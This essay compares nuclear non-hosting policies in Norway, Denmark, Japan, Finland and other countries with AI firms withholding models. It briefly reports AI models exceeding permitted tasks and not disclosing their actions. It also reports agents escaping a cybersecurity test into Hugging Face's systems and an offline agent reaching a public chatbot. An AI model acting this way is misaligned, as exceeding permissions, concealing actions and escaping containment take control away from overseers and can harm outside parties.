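# Declining dangerous capabilities: why some states and AI firms refuse to host, develop or deploy them

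## What it means to decline a dangerous capability

Some states and companies turn down dangerous capabilities they could have. Norway has belonged since 1949 to NATO, a military alliance that relies in part on nuclear weapons, but it allows none on its soil in peacetime. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre repeated this rule in the Norwegian government's *Norway and France sign mutual defence arrangement* (2026). OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, trained an AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to launch it in October 2026, but decided in late September not to. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company did so because, in internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had permission for and did not always disclose what it had done.

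Self-exclusion is a state's or firm's own decision not to host, develop or deploy a capability that it could have, at least partly because the capability is dangerous. To host a capability is to let it sit on one's territory, usually under someone else's control. To develop it is to make it, and to deploy it is to use it or let others use it. Norway refuses to host other countries' nuclear weapons, though it still counts on such weapons for protection. OpenAI decided not to offer customers a model it had already built, though it kept the model. A company that drops a model only because nobody would buy it does not meet the definition.

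### The nuclear umbrella

Norway's position makes little sense without the nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons. Strategists also call it extended deterrence. The promise is meant to prevent an attack on the ally, because a government that believes it will expect the protector to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The ally needs no warheads of its own, and the protector's can be an ocean away.

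Three NATO members, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. NATO (2026), reporting a ministerial meeting in June, calls the alliance's strategic nuclear forces (its long-range weapons) the "supreme guarantee" of its members' security, and elsewhere it singles out the American ones. Closer to a possible front, the United States keeps about 100 gravity bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, an arrangement NATO calls nuclear sharing. The figure is from a 2024 count in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on allowing stationing, installation, or deployment*. Norway does not host the bombs but belongs to the same alliance as the five countries that do, so refusing them does not by itself put a country outside the alliance's nuclear protection.

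The reach of a nuclear umbrella depends partly on how it is worded. In March 2026 France opened talks with European allies on what its nuclear arsenal could do for them, and Norway joined in May. Chronicle.lu's *Norway will come under France's nuclear umbrella, leaders say* presented this as French protection and explained that an attack on a covered country could trigger a French nuclear response. The Norwegian government more cautiously described a process for determining how French weapons can contribute to European security, and said NATO would continue to provide Norway's deterrence. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that experts broadly agree that the French and British arsenals complement the American umbrella and do not replace it.

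### Training, weights and release

An AI model of the kind OpenAI makes consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Later rounds reward it for completing tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at its time, takes many thousands of advanced chips. These chips sit in data centres, large buildings that supply the power and cooling they need. Only a handful of firms make the chips and the machines used to produce them, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes that supply chain as a chokepoint that governments can use.

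Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model using far less computing power than training took. Unlike with a bomb, a thief can copy the weights and leave the owner's copy in place. A company that releases a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which it can later withdraw, or publish the weights, which it cannot then recall.

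Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments. It comes before any release and sometimes happens without one. A model that no customer has used can still do damage. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools) escaped a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. A developer can also withhold a product without stopping work on it. The article adds that OpenAI kept refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the launch.

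### What an actor can refuse

A state can refuse to develop a capability and still host it. Germany hosts American nuclear bombs but has built none of its own, while Norway neither hosts nor builds them. Nuclear history offers a less exact example of refusing to deploy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, cites periods of the Cold War when Washington deliberately shaped its nuclear forces for stability with the Soviet Union and passed up some capacity to win a nuclear war, though this was partly a refusal to build.

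| What the actor refuses | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Norway allows no nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime | A ban on new data centres, an idea under debate in the United States |
| Developing | Germany, though it hosts American bombs, has built none | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in autumn 2026 |
| Deploying | The United States, at points in the Cold War, did not field forces designed to win a nuclear war | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public |

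The AI entry for hosting is a proposal, and it matches Norway's case imperfectly because the United States is home to many of the leading developers as well as their data centres. A small country that turned away a foreign company's data centre would be a closer parallel. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the stop to training followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. That incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, so within a few days OpenAI had stopped training one model and paused the release of another.

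Arms-control lawyers and AI companies use the word "deployment" differently. For the lawyers, it is a form of hosting and means bringing a weapon into a country, even briefly. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor suggests that a stay of about 72 hours would normally be enough. AI companies use the word to mean that a model is in use, wherever the computers are.

### Two reasons to refuse

People who defend such refusals give two largely unrelated reasons. One, the target argument, is that refusing a capability makes an attack on the state or firm less likely. A bomb at an air base gives an enemy a motive to strike the base before an aircraft can carry the bomb away. Without the bomb, the enemy loses that motive, though perhaps not others.

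Several American companies aim to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest describe how a rival government might attack before the work was finished, fearing that such systems would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way across every lever of power indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival could attack merely because it feared one. They also report that writers differ enormously over how likely a preventive war is. Being private does not protect a firm from this problem. Patell and Guest quote research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

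The source argument holds that one should refuse a capability in order not to cause, or take part in, the harm it does, whether or not anyone would attack the refuser. Its clearest nuclear statement is in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose members renounce the weapons altogether and promise not to host them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classifies hosting as a form of assisting or encouraging what the treaty prohibits. On this view, a country that lends its air base for nuclear bombs takes part in any harm they do.

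A refusal can address one argument but not the other. Norway's rule keeps a possible target off its territory in peacetime. It does much less to address the source argument, because the government openly says its defence rests on a strategy that includes nuclear weapons, and would presumably benefit from their use or the threat of it. By contrast, OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public prevents the harm the model might have done in customers' hands, but the weights still exist, and a foreign government has as much reason as before to try to steal or destroy them.

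The target argument works only if potential attackers know about the refusal and believe it. Under the source argument, a company that quietly deletes a dangerous model avoids the harm even if nobody ever finds out. The source argument is weaker where another actor may supply the capability instead, because the harm then happens anyway.

### Arms control, export controls, sabotage and disarmament

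NATO defines arms control as restraints or controls on weapons that states usually agree on mutually. Self-exclusion does not require anyone else's agreement. A common objection is that rivals will not hold back in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are unlikely to match a voluntary halt to AI development, because militaries want "precisely these hazardous capabilities". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, sets out to test the related worry that each state gains by continuing even where all would be better off stopping. These objections apply only when the refuser's aim depends on what its rivals do. A country that refuses to host foreign bombs so that nobody bombs its airfields can achieve that aim while its neighbours go on hosting, but a firm that withholds a model so that no such model exists will fail if a rival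 builds one.

A conditional commitment, meaning a promise to hold back if named rivals do the same, lies in between. The campaign group ControlAI prefers this approach. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a data-centre ban in the United States alone, which it calls "unilateral disarmament", and asks for agreements that leave no country stranded. The phrase doesn't quite fit NATO's definition of disarmament, which is the elimination of weapons, because a ban on new data centres eliminates nothing. Deleting the weights of a finished model would be a closer equivalent. Disarmament and self-exclusion can still overlap, as when a state destroys its arsenal without asking anything in return and then decides every year not to rebuild it.

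Governments impose export controls on companies from outside. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a United States government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Customers lost access, as they would have if Anthropic had decided on its own to withdraw the models, but the government made the decision. The source of the decision can be easy to miss in the American case, because American firms that withhold models usually do so by choice. According to Just Security, the state laws that bind frontier developers, in California and New York, require them to disclose what their models can do but give regulators no power to halt a deployment.

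Sabotage also comes from outside, so a country whose data centre a rival has wrecked has not declined anything. The threat of sabotage is harder to classify. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries threaten to disrupt each other's AI projects, by means ranging from cyberattacks to destroying data centres, and they suggest that the threat alone might lead governments to police themselves. Such a government's caution counts as self-exclusion, because it could still choose to accept the risk. It is acting on the target argument, except that somebody has spelled out the attack beforehand.

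The strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint starts from the same fear. The United States would try to convince its rivals in advance that, even if it acquired such powerful systems, it would not use them to threaten their survival. Its rivals would then have less reason to attack before it got them. Patell and Guest explicitly leave aside the option of not building such systems, which self-exclusion covers.

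### Hard cases

A country too poor to build a nuclear weapon is not declining to build one. It could still host another country's weapons, since hosting takes little more than a suitable site and a willing ally, so its policy of not hosting them can be a real choice. Similarly, few countries could train a frontier AI model themselves, but many have land and electricity to offer a company that can. Many cases fall between clear inability and clear refusal, and a fair test in those cases is whether the state has completed other projects of comparable cost and difficulty.

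Motives are harder to establish than means. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It gave access to a group of large technology and infrastructure organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair the flaws first. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) observes that the choice also benefited the company, which preferred to be seen as a steward and made its work harder to copy by waiting. Nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence whether it would have released the model widely had it been harmless. Since the danger was at least a stated reason, the case counts as self-exclusion, as a partial refusal with mixed motives. It would not count if the company had waited for commercial reasons alone. GPT-6.1 Astra raises the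 same doubt in a milder form, because an agent that ignores its instructions is both a hazard and a poor product.

Some refusals are temporary or conditional. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1, and had by then resumed the training it had paused. Withholding GPT-6.1 still counts as a refusal, even though it was brief. Norway's case is more serious because its policy against hosting nuclear weapons is a peacetime reservation, which applies only in peacetime and leaves wartime open. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, undertake "never under any circumstances" to allow nuclear weapons on their territory, which the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor interprets as covering armed conflict too. Norway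 could host the weapons today and does not, so it is declining them for now, but it rules out less than a treaty member does. The difference may be small for a government that mainly wants to avoid provoking a neighbour in peacetime. It matters more if the government fears an attack on its bases during a war, because the refusal can lapse when it is most needed.

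## Countries that refuse to host nuclear weapons

Norway's peacetime reservation is one of several kinds of non-hosting policy. Governments that call their countries free of nuclear weapons can differ in what they allow and how easily they can change the policy. Some may let an ally's nuclear-armed submarine dock for a few days. Some may be able to drop the policy in a single speech, while others would need two parliamentary votes, months apart. Enemies choosing targets and allies drawing up war plans both have reason to check these details.

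### What the rules bar, and when

All these policies rule out storing nuclear weapons. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, an ally that stores American bombs also supplies aircraft to drop them. In Germany, the armed forces provide fighter jets for the American bombs (Rhein-Zeitung, *Dänemark kooperiert mit Frankreich bei atomarer Abschreckung*, 2026).

Many missiles and aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a state can accept the launcher and refuse the nuclear warhead. Denmark and Norway did this in the late 1950s, when they accepted American Nike and Honest John rockets but turned down the nuclear warheads. The same question has come up over the F-35, an American fighter that Denmark flies while still refusing nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Troels Lund Poulsen, then defence minister, said that Danish F-35s would be able to carry nuclear weapons if the need arose. Peter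 Viggo Jakobsen of the Danish defence academy agreed that this was technically possible but said the aircraft would first need different equipment (Erfurth 2026, *Danmark underskriver atomaftale*).

Port calls cause the most trouble. The United States Navy has long declined to confirm or deny whether a ship carries nuclear weapons, so a government that bans nuclear-armed ships can ask and get no answer, or trust its ally to respect the ban. Norway relied on trust, and in 1975 Prime Minister Trygve Bratteli stated that it admitted foreign warships on the assumption that they had no nuclear weapons aboard. New Zealand was stricter, which strained its alliance with Washington. The question lost most of its practical importance after 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for use in battle, off American surface ships and attack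 submarines. It matters again now because the United States is developing a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for launch at sea.

The Nordic rules still allow a country to plan for nuclear war with its allies. Denmark and Norway, like every NATO member except France, sit in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. A country that hosts no nuclear weapons can also send conventional aircraft to escort the bombers that carry them.

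Many of the rules do not apply at all times. Denmark's rules out nuclear weapons "under prevailing circumstances". Trine Rosengren Pejstrup, who wrote the Danish chapter in Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, says the phrase means outside times of crisis and war. She adds that, as scholars have since pointed out, it gave Danish governments some flexibility, because they could always find that circumstances had changed. Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, takes a similar position. In February 2026, when a radio interviewer asked about hosting nuclear weapons, Defence Minister Pål Jonson replied that in a war Sweden would consider any option that could secure its survival, according to the Arms Control Association's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*.

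How easily a government can reverse its refusal depends on the legal form the refusal takes. Denmark, Norway and Sweden rely on statements by ministers, which a later government can withdraw without passing a law, although it would have to face parliament and the voters. Japan's rule rests on a prime minister's statement and on resolutions of the Diet, its parliament. An ordinary vote in parliament was enough to lift Finland's statutory ban. Lithuania put its ban in the constitution, which parliament can amend only by two votes at least three months apart, each with a two-thirds majority of all members. A treaty also commits a government to other countries. A member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has to give twelve months' notice to leave, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until it is no longer at war. The Danish formula does nearly the opposite,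 because it loosens in a crisis.

### Treaties that ban stationing

The stationing ban in Article 1 of the prohibition treaty, in force since January 2021, covers a member's own territory and any other place under its control. The article does not mention transit, although some governments at the 2017 negotiations wanted an explicit ban on it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's 72-hour threshold therefore has some importance, because the treaty does not define when transit becomes stationing.

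No NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Pejstrup recounts that in 2021 the Danish foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, told a parliamentary committee that Denmark faced no legal barrier to joining, but that doing so would go against NATO solidarity. In peacetime, Denmark already does most of what the treaty's stationing clause requires. As a NATO ally, it would find it harder to commit to keeping nuclear weapons out in wartime, and to accept the bans on threatening to use them and on encouraging anyone else to have them, because it supports a NATO policy that includes their possible use.

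Governments in Latin America began work on the first regional treaty against hosting nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States came close to attacking Cuba over the Soviet missiles there. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they signed in 1967, bars members from receiving, storing or installing nuclear weapons, whoever owns them. Similar treaties followed for the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The South Pacific treaty of 1985 lets each member decide whether to admit visiting ships and aircraft, so Australia and New Zealand could both sign it despite their opposite views on American warships.

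Unlike a national declaration, each of these zones has a protocol in which the nuclear-armed states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have ratified the Latin American protocol. For a government that accepts the target argument, this promise is a direct benefit of refusing nuclear weapons, if the nuclear powers keep it. Norway received no equivalent promise from Moscow for its declaration. The Finnish president Urho Kekkonen proposed a Nordic zone in 1963, and Norway took an interest in the idea in the 1980s. The rest of NATO found it unacceptable because the alliance treats the security of its members as indivisible, according to *Nordic nuclear non-proliferation policies* (van Dassen and Wetter, 2006).

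### Denmark and Norway in 1957

At a NATO summit in Paris in December 1957, Denmark and Norway declined to host nuclear weapons. The summit came two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the United States had put on the agenda the storage of tactical nuclear warheads and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. The Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, referred to his country's "well-known" position that it would not accept tactical nuclear weapons under prevailing circumstances. His Norwegian counterpart, Einar Gerhardsen, said Norway had no plans to store nuclear weapons or build launch sites for the missiles.

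Van Dassen and Wetter trace the origin to an earlier understanding, from when the two countries joined NATO in 1949. The two dates probably conflict less than they seem to, because Norway had announced in 1949 that it would allow no foreign bases unless it was under attack or threat of attack, and the nuclear rule of 1957 copied that pattern.

Both governments had domestic reasons. Pejstrup describes the Danish policy as a compromise between the demands of NATO membership and widespread public opposition to nuclear weapons. In Norway, the congress of Gerhardsen's own Labour Party had resolved in the spring of 1957 that the country should not take them. The argument that hosting the weapons would make a country a target also rested partly on an explicit Soviet warning. In March 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to both governments about the retaliation they could expect if they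 let other countries use their territory for nuclear war. Norway had particular reason to take notice because it shares a land border with Russia near the Kola Peninsula, where, as van Dassen and Wetter point out, the Soviet Union kept an enormous concentration of nuclear forces.

It is hard to say whether public opposition to nuclear weapons or the wish to avoid provoking Moscow counted for more, because a government could satisfy both an anti-nuclear public and a threatening neighbour by refusing to host them. A refusal that applies only in peacetime suggests the wish to avoid provoking Moscow, since someone who objects to nuclear weapons on principle has no obvious reason to admit them on the first day of a war.

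In the 1960s, the Norwegian scholar Arne Olav Brundtland made a fuller strategic case with his theory of the Nordic balance. Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO but kept out nuclear weapons and foreign bases. Sweden was neutral and heavily armed, and for a time considered building its own bomb. Finland was also neutral, but a 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union gave Moscow some say over its security. Brundtland argued that Moscow held back from pressing Finland for bases because Norway could respond by admitting American nuclear weapons, and that Norway kept those weapons out because Moscow could respond by pressing Finland.

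Under this theory, Norway's peacetime reservation restrained Moscow only because Norway remained free to end it, so a permanent ban would have removed that restraint. The evidence that the reservation had this effect is thin. In 1961 the Soviet Union demanded military consultations with Finland and then dropped the demand, as the theory predicts, but Kekkonen's personal diplomacy with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could explain this equally well. In any case, the balance no longer exists in that form, because Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

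Denmark's refusal was also incomplete, since successive governments quietly allowed American nuclear weapons in Greenland. In Europe, the two countries mostly held to their policy when NATO asked again. During the dispute over new intermediate-range missiles around 1979, van Dassen and Wetter write, both wavered in their support for the programme and took particular care to keep it out of their own region. From 1982 to 1986, a majority in the Danish parliament went further and made the government add dissenting footnotes to NATO statements. Pejstrup reports that this had little practical effect within the alliance.

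### Japan, Spain and Lithuania

Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato set out three non-nuclear principles in 1967: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Sato was seeking the return of Okinawa, the southern islands that the United States had governed since the Second World War and where it stored nuclear weapons. He needed to reassure the public that the islands' return would not bring those weapons into Japan. The Diet endorsed the principles in 1971 while considering the agreement to return Okinawa. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the principles unusual emotional weight.

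Early in 1968, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato presented Japan's three non-nuclear principles as part of a wider policy that, like Norway's, also relied on American nuclear deterrence. The third principle, which bars nuclear weapons from being brought into Japan, has no exception for wartime, so as written it is stricter than the Nordic rules. Secret understandings with Washington about ships in transit made it less strict in practice.

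Spanish voters approved their country's ban on nuclear weapons in a referendum on NATO membership on 12 March 1986. The Socialist Party had opposed joining the alliance in 1982, but its leader, Felipe González, became prime minister later that year and then decided that Spain should stay. Under the conditions he put to voters, Spain would remain outside NATO's integrated military command, continue to prohibit the installation, storage or introduction of nuclear weapons on its territory, and reduce the American military presence. Just over half of those voting said yes. The conditions made it easier for González to ask a sceptical public to approve something his own party had opposed.

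An accident gave Spain another reason to refuse. In 1966 an American bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft, and four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. Spain then stopped the United States from flying nuclear weapons over its territory. The danger came from the ally's own operations and would have existed without any enemy, so this reason for refusing is somewhat different from avoiding attack or complicity.

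Spain voted in 1986 to stay in NATO on three conditions. It gave up one at the end of the 1990s, when it joined the alliance's integrated command, but it has kept the ban on nuclear weapons. This suggests the referendum alone does not explain why the ban has lasted, since both conditions were on the same ballot.

Article 137 of Lithuania's 1992 constitution bans weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases from the country's territory. Lithuania had declared independence from the Soviet Union two years earlier, and Russian troops did not finish leaving until August 1993. The drafters had in mind the threat of a foreign army already in the country. Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, and the clause now bars its allies' nuclear weapons, such as American or French ones, as firmly as Russian ones.

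### The countries that host

Five NATO allies host American nuclear bombs under arrangements that date from the same years in which Denmark and Norway refused them. NATO argues that nuclear sharing spreads the benefits, responsibilities and risks of deterrence among its members. Hosts also gain a visible sign of American commitment that is harder to ignore in a crisis than a promise made from across the Atlantic. By NATO's reasoning, Norway and Denmark enjoy the benefits of deterrence while leaving part of the risk to others. Norway might reply that its refusal benefited everyone by lowering tension on the alliance's northern border, although the effect is hard to measure.

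Germany hosts American nuclear bombs in the west of the country but has promised never to host any in the east. The 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification bans foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany.

The group of countries that refuse to host nuclear weapons has changed. Canada, Greece and South Korea once had American nuclear weapons and no longer do, while Belarus, which had declared itself nuclear-free, has accepted Russian ones. The five current hosts and the allies that refuse to host have all relied on American nuclear protection. President Emmanuel Macron of France had, according to Rhein-Zeitung, offered years earlier to extend French nuclear protection to European partners, but he did not set out a detailed scheme until 2026.

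### France's offer

On 2 March 2026, Macron said in a speech at Île Longue, the base of France's nuclear-armed submarines, that France's vital interests had a European dimension, and he set out what he called forward deterrence. Infobae's *Dinamarca y Francia acordaron reforzar la disuasión nuclear* (2026) puts the French arsenal at about 290 warheads, and Macron promised to increase it without giving a number. He invited European allies to take part in consultations and joint exercises. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also raised the possibility of temporarily stationing French nuclear-capable aircraft in other countries. He ruled out sharing the decision to use the weapons, and he ruled out basing them in allied countries under an arrangement like NATO's.

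Temporary stationing complicates older policies, which assumed a clear difference between hosting nuclear weapons and not hosting them. Under the Nordic rules, a foreign aircraft that can carry a nuclear missile could visit a base in peacetime only without the missile. An observer on the ground may not be able to tell whether the aircraft is carrying one.

Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark accepted the invitation at once, and Britain, a nuclear power itself, was already coordinating with France. *Franco-German initiative to complement NATO's deterrence* (2026) reported that the German and French governments had announced a senior steering group for nuclear matters. Denmark and Sweden accepted, but their prime ministers repeated in a joint statement that the dialogue did not mean either country would alter its nuclear weapons doctrine, according to *Denmark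 says no to storing French nuclear weapons* (2026), a copy of a news report on the blog thaiscandemo.

Denmark's refusal was firmer than its recent language. A year earlier, when journalists asked whether Denmark would host nuclear weapons, the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that everything was on the table, according to UNN's *Frederiksen not ruling out Denmark hosting nuclear weapons* (2025). The offer of French protection without French warheads on Danish soil may have made the old refusal easier to keep.

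Norway, which joined in May, also kept its own rule, which Prime Minister Støre restated. Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and France in nuclear weapons meeting* reported that the two countries later met to discuss nuclear matters and drew up a roadmap for further work.

### Finland lifts its ban

On 17 June 2026, Finland's parliament backed lifting the country's total ban on nuclear weapons, as Euronews' *Finland's parliament passes bill in support of lifting total ban* (2026) reported. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 introduced the ban when Finland was neutral and had to consider Soviet reactions to everything it did. The ban covered import, manufacture, possession and detonation, even in wartime.

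Finland had joined NATO with that law in place, so the ally with the longest border with Russia had a stricter rule than Norway or Denmark. In a war, the Norwegian government could decide to admit nuclear weapons, while the Finnish government would first have had to get parliament to change the law. The strongest argument for repeal is that this difference helped Russia without benefiting Finland, because Russian planners could count on Finnish territory staying free of nuclear weapons even after an invasion.

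The opposing argument is that legally allowing nuclear weapons into Finland makes the country more of a target. If the weapons can arrive at short notice, a Russian commander may want to strike a Finnish air base early in a war, before they get there. This would hold even if no weapon ever came, because the possibility is enough to worry him. It is doubtful that this adds much to Finland's danger. Russia already has reasons to strike Finnish air bases in a war, because Finnish and allied aircraft would fly from them with conventional weapons.

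Russia objected to the repeal, warning that it would only escalate tension in Europe, according to *Nhật Bản nên xem xét lại chính sách phi hạt nhân*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The warning as reported there does not name Finland as a target, and it is much milder than Bulganin's letters of 1957. The article also lists the manufacture of nuclear weapons among the things that Finland now allows. That claim deserves caution because Finland, as a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has promised never to make or acquire them. The repeal opens the way to hosting them.

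Finland has not hosted any nuclear weapons so far, but it joined the French scheme in September. Within a few months, its rules went from stricter than those of Denmark, Norway and Sweden to looser. Those three still refuse to host nuclear weapons in peacetime as a matter of policy, while Finland has removed its legal ban and relies on case-by-case political decisions.

### Denmark signs with France

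The Netherlands reached an agreement with France on 2 December, and Denmark signed one a day later. The Danish agreement, Statsministeriet's *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, commits both countries to new forms of military cooperation "within the framework of the existing Danish nuclear weapons policy". Frederiksen stressed the same day that it would not bring nuclear weapons to Danish soil, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Danmark underskriver aftale med Frankrig om atomafskrækkelse* (2026). She expected better access to French intelligence and joint exercises from early 2027. A nuclear steering group of French and Danish officials had already met in Paris.

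Jakobsen told Erfurth that Danish F-35s might soon fly in exercises beside French aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, as part of what he called a combined nuclear package. He thought Denmark was unlikely to host the weapons itself, though it could do so at the end of a very long process. Cooperation could grow quite quickly, he said, if relations with Washington deteriorated.

He also argued that if Denmark one day acquired nuclear weapons, the Russians would look at it differently, because a country that has them will have other countries' weapons aimed at it. He treated this as self-evident. The argument does not cover a country that has no nuclear weapons but trains to escort French nuclear strikes, as Denmark has now chosen to do. If a Danish air base sends up escorts for such a strike, an enemy has some reason to attack the base, even though it has never held a warhead. Denmark's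 rule on nuclear weapons does not address this involvement.

### Japan considers an exception

Japan's review of its three non-nuclear principles concerns ships. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi argued for years before taking office that Japan should revise the principle against introducing nuclear weapons. Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari* reports that she has called it unrealistic for a country that depends on American nuclear deterrence. Her government planned to rewrite Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026. The current National Security Strategy contains a promise to keep to the three principles, so the government had to decide whether to retain it.

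In June the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in the ruling coalition, called for a "realistic review" of the principle, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). From July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, argued for a debate "without taboo", and peace campaigners and survivors of the atomic bombings protested. Koizumi later welcomed Finland's repeal after meeting the Finnish defence minister and, according to An ninh Thủ đô, urged Tokyo to consider a similar step.

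On 14 October Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that her government still upheld the principles but that the wording in the new documents was open to discussion. The anti-nuclear campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *非核三原則と原潜*, points out that she has rejected both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing, which in his view narrows the dispute to whether Japan will let American ships dock with nuclear weapons aboard. He quotes the precedent the government has in mind, an answer that Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada gave in parliament on 17 March 2010. Okada said that if Japan could not protect itself in an emergency without allowing a temporary port call, the government of the day would have to stake its fate on the decision and explain it to the public. Every government since, including Takaichi's, has kept to that answer.

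Japan has thus had an emergency exception for sixteen years, but only in a committee's record. Writing it into the National Security Strategy would change what other countries expect a Japanese government to do more than what that government may do. Supporters want this change so that China, which is enlarging its nuclear arsenal, will believe that American nuclear forces could operate from Japanese ports.

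A late-November draft of recommendations from the Japanese government's panel of experts would "continue to maintain" the three non-nuclear principles and record in the notes the view that Japan should revise the one against introducing nuclear weapons into the country, according to HeadTopics' *政府提言で非核三原則「維持」明記、見直し論も併記*. Around the same time, UA.News reported in *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*, drawing on The Japan Times, that the government meant to keep the principles in the new documents and proposed an explicit exception for emergencies. The cabinet was expected to decide in the second half of December, according to Jiji Press's *核政策転換、初の検討へ* (2026).

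*Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for China's state news agency, predicts that ships and submarines with the new American cruise missile will need regular calls at Yokosuka and Sasebo, and that an exception for these visits would effectively give American nuclear weapons a presence in Japan. China has an obvious interest in keeping those weapons out, so the column is better evidence of how Beijing wants Tokyo to see the exception than of its likely effects.

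Yoshiaki Yano, a retired general, is unlikely to share Beijing's view, since he wants Japan to consider building its own nuclear weapons. In an interview with Kubota (2026), in *安保３文書改定 日本堅守の盾*, he opposed nuclear sharing because he thought it would increase the danger on Japanese soil without adding to deterrence. The American president would still decide whether to fire, he argued, and would do so according to American interests. He was arguing against shared bombs on Japanese bases, which Takaichi has rejected, but part of his argument also applies to port calls. A port hosting a nuclear-armed submarine may attract an attack, and Japan would have no say over whether the submarine fired. The added risk is smaller than with shared bombs because the submarine leaves, and because Yokosuka would probably already be a target in an emergency serious enough to trigger the exception.

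### The rules in December 2026

The table shows each country's position in early December 2026, before the Japanese cabinet's decision.

| Country | What it refuses | Does the refusal cover wartime? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Nuclear weapons on its soil; it admits warships on the assumption that they carry none | No | Government declarations since 1957 |
| Denmark | Deployment and transit | No, it holds "under prevailing circumstances" | Government declarations since 1957, confirmed in the agreement with France |
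| Sweden | Nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime | No, the defence minister has left it open | Government statements |
| Finland | Nothing by a total legal ban since parliament's vote in June; it hosts none | No | The ban was in a 1987 statute |
| Spain | Installation, storage and introduction | Yes, the referendum terms make no exception | Terms of the 1986 referendum |
| Lithuania | Weapons of mass destruction and foreign bases | Yes | Article 137 of the constitution |
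| Japan | Possession, manufacture and introduction | Mostly; governments since 2010 have held that they could allow a port call in an emergency, and a written exception is under review | Prime minister's statement of 1967 and Diet resolutions |
| Members of the prohibition treaty | Stationing, installation and deployment | Yes | Treaty, with twelve months' notice to leave |
| Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye | They host American bombs; Germany may host none in the former East Germany | Not applicable, except for the former East Germany, where the ban is permanent | NATO nuclear sharing; for eastern Germany, the 1990 treaty |

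## Does a dangerous capability make its owner or host a target?

Denmark and Norway kept American warheads off their soil partly because Moscow had warned them what to expect otherwise. The target argument makes a general claim out of that warning, and it needs four premises:

1. An enemy aims at the capability itself.
2. It therefore aims at the place where the capability is.
3. It would be less likely to strike that place if the capability were not there.
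4. The safety that the refuser gains outweighs the deterrence that it gives up.

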